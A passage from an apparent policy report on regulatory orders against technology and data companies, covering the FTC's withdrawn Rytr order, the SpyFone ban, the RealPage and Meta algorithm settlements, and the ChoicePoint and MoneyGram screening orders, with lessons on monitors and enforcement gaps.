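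Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* identified setting aside the Rytr order as the FTC's first action under the AI Action Plan. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* counted only a handful of cases in 25 years in which the FTC had reopened an order without a petition from the company, and in nearly all of them the agency had modified the order instead of cancelling it.

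It is unclear whether Rytr has brought the tool back. Hogan Lovells listed customer testimonials among the uses Rytr currently offers, but the firm's description closely follows the 2024 complaint, so it is weak evidence that Rytr revived the feature.

### Whether the withdrawal was justified

The best argument for withdrawal is that the FTC could compel documents but did not cite a single deceived customer or published fake review. An agency that can ban a tool because someone might misuse it could ban almost any general-purpose software. Rytr's agreement to the order is weak evidence for the FTC's case, because a company with $3.8 million in annual revenue had good reason to avoid a lawsuit over a feature it had already dropped.

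The usage records are the best argument against withdrawal. Honest drafting might explain a few dozen reviews of movers from one user, but not 83,000. Rytr held the records, so it arguably had reason to know what some subscribers were doing, which is the condition Ferguson himself set. The law also covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC did not need proof that the reviews had fooled anyone. Consumer groups stressed the potential harm. Consumer Reports (2024) described how heavily shoppers rely on reviews, and Truth in Advertising (2024) argued that fake ones reward bad businesses at the expense of honest ones.

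The commissioners acknowledged that the usage records came closest to showing knowledge. But the complaint had not alleged that Rytr knew the reviews would deceive anyone, and they treated this omission as enough to defeat the claim. They were less careful when they wrote that the complaint itself acknowledged honest uses for the tool, including an editable first draft of a review. The paragraph they cited says only that the service writes genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort, and a later paragraph alleges that the tool has almost no legitimate use.

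The legal criticism of the complaint was sound, but it did not require the FTC to abandon the case. The agency could have issued a new complaint based on what Rytr knew, or negotiated a limit on how many reviews one subscriber could generate. Either would have answered the comparison of Rytr to a pencil maker, which cannot see what its customers write, because Rytr could count every review.

The reversal matters for any order that would restrict access to a frontier model, because such an order would usually be based on what a customer might do with the model. Rytr shows that an order based on that reasoning is vulnerable when it depends on an agency. A new president's policy and two votes were enough to undo the order, and the company did not need to prove that circumstances had changed. Political intervention similarly softened an export settlement with ZTE.

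### SpyFone and the ban on its chief executive

SpyFone was the trading name of Support King, a company run by Zuckerman. It sold apps, which critics call stalkerware, for secretly monitoring another person's phone. The buyer had to disable some of the phone's protections to install the app, which then appeared in the settings as "System Service". The app gave the buyer the phone's photos, text messages, web history and location. One version could also turn on the microphone and record calls.

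The FTC accused Zuckerman and the company of selling secret surveillance without taking reasonable steps to ensure that buyers used it lawfully. It also accused them of lax security. In August 2018 an intruder obtained data on about 2,200 people from the company's server. Zuckerman told customers that the company was working with security firms and would cooperate with the police, but the FTC said he did neither.

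The agency announced a settlement in September 2021 and made it final on December 20 by four votes to none. The order bans Support King and Zuckerman from selling or promoting any surveillance app, service or business (FTC, 2021). The company also had to delete its illegally collected data and notify the owners of the phones. Any business Zuckerman controls that collects personal information online must have a security programme that an outside assessor checks every two years.

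Support King later ceased to operate, but in December 2022 the news site TechCrunch reported that the business was "back in all but name". The privacy blogger who writes as Dissent (2022), in *Support King, banned by FTC, linked to new phone spying operation*, relayed the report at the time. Techdirt's *Stalkerware Banned By The FTC Is Still Doing Plenty Of Stalking* summarised the evidence:

- Developers who worked for Support King also worked for Aztec Labs, which built and maintained a monitoring app called SpyTrac.
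- SpyTrac's server held cloud-storage keys that Support King shared with GovAssist, another of Zuckerman's businesses. The same keys opened the storage of OneClickMonitor, an older monitoring product that Zuckerman said he had shut down because of the ban.
- TechCrunch was able to access SpyFone data that the company should have deleted under the order.

Zuckerman denied any connection with SpyTrac or Aztec Labs and said that SpyTrac's technical lead had worked for Support King only as a contractor, until October 2021. Soon afterward, the websites of Support King, SpyTrac and Aztec Labs went offline. The timing is suspicious, and the shared keys are hard to explain innocently, but they do not prove that Zuckerman ran or profited from the new app.

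TechCrunch found the link because it had received a large set of leaked SpyTrac data, according to The American Bazaar. SpyTrac was sold openly, but an ordinary observer had no way to connect it to a banned seller. The outside assessor was not looking for such a link either, because the assessor's job was to check data security in businesses that Zuckerman acknowledged.

The first assessor did even that job badly. On March 6, 2023, FTC staff wrote to Zuckerman that he was violating the order, partly because the assessor had accepted assurances without examining the evidence behind them. Over the following year Zuckerman improved the security programme under FTC oversight and hired a new assessor, who found it adequate in February 2024. The FTC later described him as non-compliant in three of four years. It mentioned neither a fine nor SpyTrac in that account.

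In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel the order, or at least to exempt his new businesses from its reporting and audit duties. He said compliance cost more than $100,000 a year and served no purpose now that SpyFone had closed. The agency received 27 public comments, about 21 of them opposed. Of the six in favour, two came from close friends of Zuckerman and one from Zuckerman himself.

Ferguson and Meador refused the request in an order dated December 5, 2025. Zuckerman had sworn that his businesses had no connection to data collection, and the commissioners replied that, in that case, his duties would cost him very little. But the assessments showed that the businesses did collect significant amounts of personal information. The commissioners also ruled that SpyFone's closure was a foreseeable result of the ban and so could not justify lifting it.

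With Zuckerman, the commissioners asked whether anything had changed since 2021 and stressed the public interest in keeping final orders final, whereas with Rytr they asked whether the original case had been right. Rytr would probably have lost under the approach used for Zuckerman, because its conduct had not changed in the year since its order. There are fair reasons for treating the two differently. SpyFone's apps were hidden from the people they spied on, the leak had exposed real victims, and Zuckerman did not argue that the original complaint was legally defective. But the Rytr order does not discuss finality, which the same commissioners had treated as important less than three weeks before.

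### Why the order names Zuckerman

If the SpyFone order had bound only Support King, it would have had little effect after the company closed. A former chief executive who is not bound by an order is generally free to sell the same product through an unrelated company. This is especially easy with software, because there is no factory to move and the business can relaunch under another name within weeks.

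Because the order names Zuckerman, the ban applies to him whatever company he works through, and the security duties extend to every business he controls that collects personal information online. The order also gave the FTC a reason to keep inspecting his affairs after SpyFone had gone. Eva Galperin, a stalkerware expert quoted in The American Bazaar, said Zuckerman had hoped people would forget why the ban covered him as well as the company. In *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO's Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025), the privacy group EPIC also welcomed the FTC's refusal to weaken the order.

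Rytr's order named no individual, so a founder who left could probably have built the same review tool elsewhere.

A personal ban still has gaps. It does not bind the developers, who know how to build the product, unless they knowingly help the banned person evade it. The FTC must also prove who is behind a new company, which a banned seller can contest, as Zuckerman's denial shows. Nor does the ban prevent deception in other trades. On October 22, 2026, the FTC (2026) announced a suit against Zuckerman, GovAssist and a second company, Entry, alleging that they had impersonated the US government to sell passport services. *Lawsuit Filed Against Two Companies for Alleged Passport Service Scams* (Diaz, 2026) reported that the defendants had allegedly taken over $40 million from more than 300,000 people since October 2023 and had bought or posted fake reviews.

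The scheme allegedly began while FTC staff were overseeing the repair of Zuckerman's security programme. Selling passport services is not surveillance, and the charges Diaz lists do not include a violation of the 2021 order, so the timing does not mean that staff missed a breach of the ban. Whittaker, who also wrote the SpyTrac report, noted in *Phony visa application and passport sites face U.S. government crackdown* (2026) that the court could shut the business down. Zuckerman did not comment, and the court has not yet ruled.

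### The FTC's approach to AI in 2026

The FTC has continued to bring cases against AI companies since the Rytr decision. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), a lawyer's survey from August, describes a "dual approach" in which the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them.

The FTC alleged that Air AI and its owners misled small businesses about how much they would earn from its AI products and about refunds. The proposed order carries an $18 million judgment and bars Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities. In another case, a media company and two marketing firms claimed that their "Active Listening" service used AI to target advertisements based on conversations near people's devices. According to the FTC, the companies did not listen to conversations and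 instead resold email lists at a markup. The media company agreed to pay $880,000, and the marketing firms agreed to pay $25,000 each.

The FTC is therefore still willing to ban a company and the people who run it from a whole line of business, but it now wants a false statement by the seller or some other clear violation first. It applies the same approach to fake reviews. On the day it withdrew the Rytr order, it sent ten companies warning letters about possible breaches of its rule on consumer reviews. In May 2026 the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general sued Premium Home Service, which had allegedly posted invented five-star reviews of fake repair businesses, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026). Enforcement now targets the business that posts the reviews, and the maker of the writing tool only if it knew of the fraud.

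The FTC is still concerned with how AI systems behave. Under a policy statement it proposed on July 1, 2026, a company may be deceiving its users if it designs a system to put other goals ahead of accuracy without clearly disclosing that design. The theory depends on users getting something other than what they expect, so it would not cover a company that sold a dangerous capability and described it truthfully.

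This gives AI companies a reason not to promise that they will screen their users, since a company that breaks such a promise risks an FTC case for deception, while one that makes no promise is harder for the FTC to pursue. State law may fill part of the gap. Hogan Lovells expects that state regulators may bring more AI cases under their own consumer protection laws, and the Action Plan's instruction to review old orders applies only to the FTC.

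## RealPage and Meta's housing advertisements: limits on what an algorithm may do

Rytr and SpyFone each had to give up a product. RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, and Meta, which sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram, settled with the US Justice Department. Both kept their products and customers but had to change how their software works. RealPage's decree mainly limits the data its software may use, while Meta's settlement sets numerical targets for the results its software must achieve.

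### How pooled data could align rents

RealPage is the largest US provider of commercial software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. Two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, used private records from competing landlords, including applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy. Tenants sued after ProPublica investigated the company in 2022. The Justice Department filed an antitrust complaint in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025.

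Landlords compete partly because they cannot see each other's books. An owner with ten empty apartments does not know whether the building across the street is also struggling or what discounts it gives, so the owner may cut rents to fill them. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which sets out the case for the settlement, argues that pooled data weakens that pressure. Each landlord's recommended rent reflected what renters had paid its rivals, and the same model produced all the recommendations. Competing landlords could therefore respond to the market in similar ways without speaking to each other.

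The department also objected to rules built into the software. RealPage calculated a market range from competitors' rents, say $1,800 to $2,200 for a one-bedroom apartment. According to the complaint, the software could recommend a rent above $2,200 but not one below $1,800. Another rule raised the recommended rent once a type of apartment reached its target occupancy. If most landlords in an area followed these recommendations, rents would rise more easily than they fell.

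Whether the software raised rents is harder to judge. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. One landlord's figures are not enough to separate the software's effect from the wider market's. A lawyer for RealPage said the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Because the parties settled, no trial in the federal government's case tested either account.

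### What RealPage agreed to change

The parties filed the decree on November 24, 2025, without any admission of wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) treats two uses of data separately. "Runtime operation" is what the software does when it recommends a rent for a particular building. "Model training" is the earlier analysis of data that teaches the software to make predictions, such as how likely a tenant is to renew.

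At runtime, RealPage may not use private data about buildings with other owners, with narrow exceptions. If a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building to borrow data from, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same data for two competing owners in one area. RealPage may also make some use of survey data it collected before September 30, 2024.

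RealPage may train its models on competitors' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in effect. A database copy that is at least 16 months old counts as meeting the second condition, because only about 7% of US leases run longer than a year. Old data can still show how tenants generally respond to a rent increase, but it reveals much less about which buildings are having trouble finding tenants now. RealPage may train only one model on the rents themselves, and that model predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer.

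The decree also limits the geographic detail the models can use. Three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, so they could learn that tenants renew leases more often in Texas than in Ohio, but not that they renew more often in Dallas than in Houston. No other model trained on competitors' private data may distinguish between areas within the country. The department accepted state-level differences because the rental markets in its complaint were metropolitan areas, which tend to be smaller than states.

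RealPage also had to change several features:

- If a landlord lets the software accept recommended rents automatically, the landlord must set the limits for doing so.
- Any cap on how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's must be the same for increases and decreases, and the landlord chooses the percentage.
- The landlord must be able to let recommendations fall below the market range by as much as they can rise above it.
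- When a type of apartment reaches its target occupancy, the software may raise the recommendation only on the basis of that building's own information.
- RealPage may not pay landlords to accept recommendations or make it harder to reject them.

RealPage had to comply with most of these duties starting 180 days after the court entered an interim order, whether or not the court had given final approval.

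### The monitor and the penalties

Clearview's order gave nobody the right to inspect the company, while RealPage must accept a monitor whom the Justice Department selects and the court appoints. RealPage pays the monitor, but the department approves the terms and the work plan. The monitor can interview employees, inspect the software's code and obtain documents on how RealPage trains its models. The monitor reports to the department annually and serves a three-year term, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

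This access suits the restrictions, because training records, if complete, can show whether a model used nine-month-old leases from a competitor. Renters cannot check this themselves, and they will not see the monitor's reports, which the decree keeps confidential except in legal proceedings or where the law requires disclosure. The public may therefore learn of a breach only if the department goes to court.

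The decree also makes a breach easier to prove than in an ordinary contempt case. RealPage agreed that the department need only show that a violation was more likely than not. It also agreed that a court can enforce terms that are specific and reasonably detailed, even if they are not "clear and unambiguous", and promised not to cite hardship as a reason to modify the decree. The department can seek further remedies within five years if it decides that the decree has not fully redressed the violations.

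The decree lasts seven years, but after four years the department can end it by giving notice that it is no longer necessary or in the public interest. A later administration could therefore release RealPage in 2030 without showing the change of circumstances that a company must show under *Rufo*.

### Criticism and present status

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had defended it, calling it "as good as any relief we would get" (Reuters, 2025, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price*). The department said that at trial it would have sought injunctions on the same three subjects: shared data, product features and RealPage's meetings with landlords.

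Others were less impressed with the settlement. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could continue "mostly with business as usual". The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asked how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules, and why the software could still use competitors' data that landlords entered themselves.

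On the second question, the decree does have a gap. The runtime ban applies to "Unaffiliated Property Data", which the decree defines to exclude anything a landlord enters about a competitor's building. RealPage may not train models on such entries or show them to other landlords, but the decree does not stop its software from using them to recommend a rent to the landlord who entered them. The department acknowledged that entries in one RealPage product, Lease Rent Options, had included private information about competitors. A landlord who learned a rival's true rents over the phone could apparently still enter them and get a recommendation based on them.

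The institute's other question is harder to answer. Landlords who use the same software may set similar rents even if it uses only public data, because they share its method. The feature changes reduce this risk by giving each landlord more control, but only if landlords use it. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the department told the court in May 2026 that the settlement fully resolved its concerns.

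The federal decree did not end the litigation. A group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the deal made their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October a Tennessee federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in renters' separate class action against RealPage and dozens of landlords. With that much money at stake, RealPage had reason to stop pooling data even without the decree. But the class action mainly made the defendants pay for past conduct, while the decree gives an outsider access to the code.

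### LivCor and the other landlords

RealPage's decree does not bind the landlords who use its software. They could switch to another company's software that pools data in the same way, or exchange information with competitors directly. To restrict the landlords, the government therefore needed separate decrees, which it could get only from those it had sued.

LivCor, a Chicago company, agreed to a federal decree in December 2025 and to a second one with nine states in June 2026. Under the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal With Prejudice* (2026), LivCor pays the states $7 million and admits nothing. In those states, its own pricing software may not use other companies' private data to recommend rents or train models. The software also may not pool rents or occupancy from buildings that LivCor manages for different owners. LivCor's employees may not seek competitors'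 private data for setting rents by phone, email or any other means. This closes the gap in RealPage's decree for LivCor, but not for landlords that haven't been sued.

To use another company's pricing software, LivCor must give the states 30 days' notice and normally obtain a certificate from the vendor that the product complies. The certificate's reliability depends on the vendor, which has an interest in making the sale. Now that the court has approved RealPage's decree, LivCor can still use RealPage's software without a certificate.

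The states also protected themselves against a change of policy in Washington. If the Justice Department decides not to seek a monitor for LivCor, or the court has not approved the federal decree by December 23, 2026, the states can ask for a monitor themselves. Their judgment lasts four years, and each of the nine attorneys general decides separately whether to end it early for their state. The judge entered the judgment that month, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

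Other landlords have accepted similar terms. The court has approved a federal decree with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, Courthouse News reported. The Justice Department proposed decrees for Willow Bridge in July 2026 and for Pinnacle in September. Pinnacle will have to accept a monitor if it breaks its decree or uses another company's pricing software without the required certificate, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

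### Meta's housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience for a housing advertisement, but Meta's software decides which members of that audience see it. On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing, and it obtained a settlement on June 27, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update With Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023). The department alleged that the software skewed audiences by sex and race even when the advertiser had not asked for it.

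Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act at the time, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. The sum was trivial for Meta, so the settlement's value lay in its other terms. Meta may not offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to characteristics the Act protects. It also had to build the Variance Reduction System, which narrows the gap between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who see it.

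Suppose a landlord picks an audience that is half women and half men, and the advertisement is shown 1,000 times, 620 of them to women. Women make up 62% of the actual audience and 50% of the eligible one, so the gap, which the settlement calls "variance", is 12 percentage points. The system then makes the advertisement more likely to reach men. If 480 of the next 1,000 views go to women, their total is 1,100 out of 2,000, or 55%, and the gap shrinks to 5 points.

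The settlement left the targets for later negotiation, and the two sides agreed on them in January 2023. The targets set the share of housing advertisements, known as "coverage", that must have a gap of no more than 10%, and the share that must have a gap of no more than 5%. These shares rose in stages. Meta does not ask users their race, so the system estimates it statistically from their surnames and places of residence.

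### What the reviewer found

The settlement required an independent reviewer, and the consulting firm Guidehouse issued its first report on June 29, 2023. An early Guidehouse report shows that Meta met all four targets:

| Characteristic | Largest gap allowed | Target share of advertisements | Share Meta achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| Sex | 5% | 73.4% | 86.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
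| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 52.6% | 57.6% |

In a later period beginning September 1, the targets for race rose to 80.1% and 56.8%. Guidehouse found that Meta achieved 81.3% and 58.8%. Meta had beaten the earlier 10% target by about six points but beat the new one by little more than one. The stricter target was therefore close to what the system was delivering, whereas the early targets for sex had left a lot of room.

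Guidehouse recalculated the shares and, in this and other reports, found no difference from Meta's figures, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied. Because it did not have detailed records of individual showings, it also tested the method on an artificial dataset. Its reviews are good evidence that Meta applied the agreed formula correctly, but weaker evidence that the underlying records were accurate. They would not reveal housing advertisements that Meta had failed to classify as housing.

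The order deserves more credit here than Clearview's, since Meta built the system to satisfy the settlement. In July 2023, though, Meta announced plans in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* to extend the system to other kinds of advertising, which the housing targets did not require.

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer obliges Meta to meet the targets or submit to reviews. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but anyone who suspects the gaps have widened would have to prove it without Guidehouse's regular figures.

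### What a numerical target can verify

Meta's targets were easy to check because the parties had agreed in advance on the formula, the data and the passing score. The ads run on Meta's own platform, so Meta has a record of each time one is shown. A reviewer with those records only has to repeat the calculation, and a court could establish a breach by comparing the result with the passing score.

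RealPage's decree has no comparable target. The monitor can verify that the software no longer uses forbidden data, but rents in a city could still move together even if RealPage complied fully. A target for rents would have been hard to write because rents also move together when wages rise or too few homes are built, so the rental market lacks a natural baseline like Meta's eligible audience.

A target also covers only what the parties chose to measure. In the early period, Meta was in compliance even though nearly a fifth of its housing advertisements had a gap of more than 10% for race. The target measures the size of the gap but not its direction, so Meta would get the same passing score whether those advertisements disadvantaged different groups or mostly left out Black users. The published shares do not show which was the case.

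The baseline can be unfair. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white suburb, the eligible audience will be mostly white, and the system will reproduce that mix. Errors in estimating race can also hide some differences. And the targets measure who saw an advertisement, not who rented the home.

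## ChoicePoint and MoneyGram: orders to screen customers

Meta and RealPage had to change how their software worked. An order can instead leave the product unchanged and require the seller to screen its customers. A company that sells access to AI models would probably accept this duty more readily than a ban on a class of buyers, because it could keep every customer who passed. The FTC obtained court orders that required screening against ChoicePoint, which sold personal records, in 2006 and against MoneyGram, which transfers cash, in 2009. It later accused both companies of violating the orders, and both paid to settle.

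### How identity thieves became ChoicePoint customers

ChoicePoint, based near Atlanta, held billions of records on Americans, including Social Security numbers, bank account numbers and credit histories. It had more than 50,000 subscribers, among them insurers, landlords, banks, debt collectors and private investigators. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows a company to supply credit reports only for certain purposes, and requires it to make reasonable efforts to verify who each new buyer is and what the buyer wants the reports for. ChoicePoint therefore asked applicants for documents showing that they ran a real business with a lawful reason to buy.

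Identity thieves sent in false documents and got accounts. ChoicePoint said that the criminals had used stolen identities to create papers that passed its checks, according to Insurance Journal's *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months* (2005). This makes the fraud sound hard to detect. The FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) describes much cruder applications, which ChoicePoint approved without further inquiry:

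- Tax papers showed that a business had cancelled its registration a few days before it applied.
- Applicants gave a commercial mail drop or an apartment as their business address.
- Supposedly separate businesses applied from the same fax number.
- Some applicants left out basic details, even their last name.
- ChoicePoint's own internal reports linked some applicants to possible fraud.

ChoicePoint sold identity checks to other companies, yet the FTC alleged that it had not used readily available products for verifying businesses. It also did little to monitor subscribers once they had an account. One supposed apartment-leasing firm bought many more credit reports than it had apartments. A cap on purchases, like the limits that the drug distributor McKesson agreed to place on pharmacies' opioid orders, might have stopped that account even if its paperwork had been perfect.

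Police subpoenas had been alerting ChoicePoint to fraudulent accounts since 2001. In September 2004 the company found suspicious activity by a few customers around Los Angeles. In February 2005 it notified about 35,000 Californians, as state law required, and this notice, rather than a regulator's inspection, made the problem public. ChoicePoint then notified people elsewhere, bringing the total to 163,000. The FTC linked at least 800 cases of identity theft to the sales.

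### The 2006 order

In January 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to a consent decree without admitting the allegations. According to the FTC, the company had to verify the identity of businesses that applied for credit reports, visit some of their premises and audit how subscribers used the reports. It also had to run a security programme and have an independent professional audit it every two years until 2026. It paid a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million to compensate consumers.

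The duty to audit use covers customers who pass every identity check but order reports for an illegal purpose, as a genuine private investigator could.

The $15 million was about 1.4% of ChoicePoint's 2005 revenue of $1.058 billion. The law allowed a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The thieves obtained nearly 10,000 credit reports, so if a court had counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty would have been close to $25 million.

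ChoicePoint had already made its most costly change by then. In March 2005 it stopped selling sensitive data such as Social Security numbers, except when a consumer's own transaction required it, when a large accredited company needed to authenticate existing customers, or when the buyer was a government agency. According to ChoicePoint's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2005, the decision mainly affected small businesses. IT World Canada reported that the company gave up more than $15 million of business with small and midsize accounts because it could not check their credentials cheaply enough. The lost business was worth about as much as the settlement.

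The change went against ChoicePoint's corporate culture, which Government Executive's *The Data Racket* (2005) described as built on pleasing and trusting customers. Honest small businesses lost access along with the thieves, but the accounts ChoicePoint dropped brought in less than 2% of its revenue. A seller whose riskiest customers are also its largest would find it much harder to drop them.

### The monitoring tool that ChoicePoint switched off

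In April 2008 ChoicePoint turned off an electronic tool that monitored access to one of its databases, and the company didn't notice for four months. During that time an unknown person searched the database for 30 days, which exposed the personal information of 13,750 people. The FTC alleged that ChoicePoint would probably have caught the intruder much earlier if the tool had been running, and that the failure violated the 2006 order.

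A ChoicePoint spokesman blamed human error and said the company had added safeguards to prevent a repeat, according to *FTC Reprimands ChoicePoint for Latest Data Breach Incident*. The blog PogoWasRight noted a competing explanation, that a former government customer had failed to secure its login, though both may be true. Checking a buyer at sign-up does not show who uses the account later, so a seller also has to monitor accounts after the sale.

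The outside audits could easily have missed this lapse, because it lasted four months and the audits were two years apart. The FTC learned of the breach because ChoicePoint reported it.

In October 2009 the court entered a stricter version of the order. ChoicePoint, by then a subsidiary of the publisher Reed Elsevier, paid $275,000 and had to report to the FTC every two months for two years on how it protected the database. The payment was $20 for each person exposed, or a little over two hours of the company's 2005 revenue. That was too little to give a company of that size much reason to invest in checking its own controls, although there is a reasonable case for leniency towards a company that reports itself, since a heavy fine would discourage others from doing the same.

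### MoneyGram's agents and the fraud they handled

MoneyGram serves most of its customers through agents, such as shops, which take cash from senders, pay it out to recipients and earn a commission. In 2009 it had about 180,000 agent locations. It needed to screen these agents because they decided whether a criminal could collect the money.

In a typical fraud, a caller tells an elderly person that they have won a lottery and must pay the taxes first. The victim sends cash through MoneyGram, and the caller or an accomplice can collect it within ten minutes. Once it is collected, the victim cannot get a refund. An honest agent might stop the payment by checking the recipient's identification, but a corrupt one can accept a false document or run the scam itself. In a sample of fraud complaints about agents in Ontario, 2,610 of the 2,655 driver's licence numbers the agents recorded did not exist,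 according to the FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2009).

MoneyGram had adopted a "Know Your Agent" policy in 2003, with background checks and continuing reviews, but the FTC alleged that the company did not follow it. MoneyGram signed up or kept dozens of Canadian agents that its larger rival, Western Union, had suspended or terminated over suspected fraud. Managers rejected anti-fraud proposals as too costly and disciplined or fired some of the employees who pressed for them.

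The worst agents were easy to identify. In 2006, 151 Canadian agents, about 10% of those that received money from the United States, accounted for 96% of the fraud complaints about those transfers. But the same agents received 83% of the money, so dropping them would have eliminated most of MoneyGram's business from the United States to Canada.

MoneyGram had already promised to reform in an agreement with 44 states and the District of Columbia that took effect in June 2008. From late May to December of that year, it received 224 complaints about one Canadian agent, more than one a day. The FTC said the company took meaningful action only in early 2009, when pressure from federal law enforcement led it to terminate many corrupt agents.

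### What the 2009 order required

The court entered the FTC's order on October 21, 2009, and MoneyGram paid $18 million, again without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Final Judgment* (2009) required the company to verify each prospective agent's identity, run background checks and ask whether the applicant had owned another money-transfer business that closed over fraud.

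The order also required MoneyGram to review any existing agent location that drew two or more fraud complaints in 30 days, or whose complaints reached 5% of the transfers it paid out in a month. If MoneyGram did not finish the review within 14 days, it had to suspend the agent until it did. It had to terminate an agent that "may be complicit" in fraud, and at least restrict one that was not taking "appropriate steps" to prevent it.

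No outside monitor enforced these duties. MoneyGram sent the FTC its complaint data every month and a sworn compliance report every year for about five years. The FTC could also inspect its premises, demand further reports and have staff pose as customers. The monthly data let the agency see rising complaints without waiting for a leak, which put it in a much better position than the groups that police Clearview's order. But the data came from MoneyGram, which the FTC later accused of failing to record some complaints, and most victims never complained to the company.

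### How MoneyGram spared its largest agents

In a motion to the court, the FTC (2018) set out the breaches, which MoneyGram neither admitted nor denied. The company often disciplined or terminated small "mom and pop" agents but was much more lenient with large chains. It placed no restrictions on one chain until mid-2013, although that chain had drawn more fraud complaints than any other agent worldwide. At some of the chain's locations, more than half of the money transfer activity was confirmed fraud or linked to fraud. MoneyGram did not suspend any of the chain's locations until about May 2017.

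MoneyGram's written guidelines from April 2013 called for suspending a location when fraud made up more than 75% of its transactions and terminating it above 90%. A shop that paid out 100 transfers a month, 70 of them fraudulent, would not have met the guideline for suspension, even though the order required a review as soon as complaints reached 5%.

MoneyGram's guidelines took advantage of vague drafting. The order specified when MoneyGram had to review an agent but then required only "appropriate steps", which left the company room to write its own standard. Exact wording did not always help. The order treated each shop in a chain as a separate agent, to be judged on its own conduct, but MoneyGram's policy was to terminate a chain's locations only if the chain itself was complicit. Its contracts with large chains also often gave it no right to terminate individual shops for fraud.

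The commercial motive is an inference, since the FTC did not publish what the chains were worth to MoneyGram. But the difference in how the two groups were treated is consistent with that motive, because a chain can move its business and its honest customers to a competitor, while a single corner shop has little bargaining power.

### The blocking system that failed for 18 months

In April 2015 MoneyGram introduced software to hold suspicious transfers and stop known fraudsters from collecting money, but it malfunctioned until October 2016. MoneyGram also failed to add people linked to fraud to the system's watch list, so they could keep collecting money. The company processed at least $125 million in additional fraudulent transfers during this period, according to the Justice Department's *MoneyGram International Inc. Agrees to Extend Deferred Prosecution Agreement, Forfeits $125 Million*.

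Besides its FTC order, MoneyGram was bound at the time by a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, which held criminal charges in reserve. In the five-year agreement, signed in November 2012, MoneyGram admitted aiding wire fraud between 2004 and 2009. It also agreed to hire a monitor who would report regularly to the department for five years (UPI, 2018). The sworn annual reports to the FTC ended at about the time the software began to fail, but the monitor's term covered the whole 18 months.

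The failure lasted that long despite the monitor's presence. The Justice Department said that MoneyGram had "inadequately disclosed" weaknesses in its programme, but neither its announcement nor the FTC's motion explains what the monitor had noticed. A monitor who relies on a company's account of its own software may not learn that it has stopped working. Regular test transfers to names on the watch list could have revealed the problem, and would have required no cooperation beyond access to the system.

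ChoicePoint had a similar lapse, in which a control was officially in place but did nothing for months. Neither failure visibly interrupted service. Unlike a broken payment system, which customers complain about at once, a broken fraud filter lets more transactions through and may even increase the company's sales.

### How long enforcement took and what it cost

The FTC's earliest dated evidence that MoneyGram's rules contradicted the order is from April 2013, five and a half years before the settlement. The company had already failed to act against the large chain by then, so the breach probably began earlier.

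| Conduct | Earliest dated sign | Settlement | Interval | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChoicePoint sells to identity thieves | Subpoenas, 2001 | January 2006 | About 5 years | $15 million |
| ChoicePoint breaches its order | Tool switched off, April 2008 | October 2009 | 18 months | $275,000 |
| MoneyGram keeps corrupt agents | Company aware of fraud, January 2004 | October 2009 | Nearly 6 years | $18 million |
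| MoneyGram breaches its order | Suspension guidelines, April 2013 | November 2018 | 5.5 years | $125 million |

The 2009 payment of $18 million was about a fifth of the $84.6 million in losses that US consumers had reported to MoneyGram over the previous five years. An FTC survey had found that only about a quarter of victims reported the fraud to the company, so the payment was a much smaller share of actual losses.

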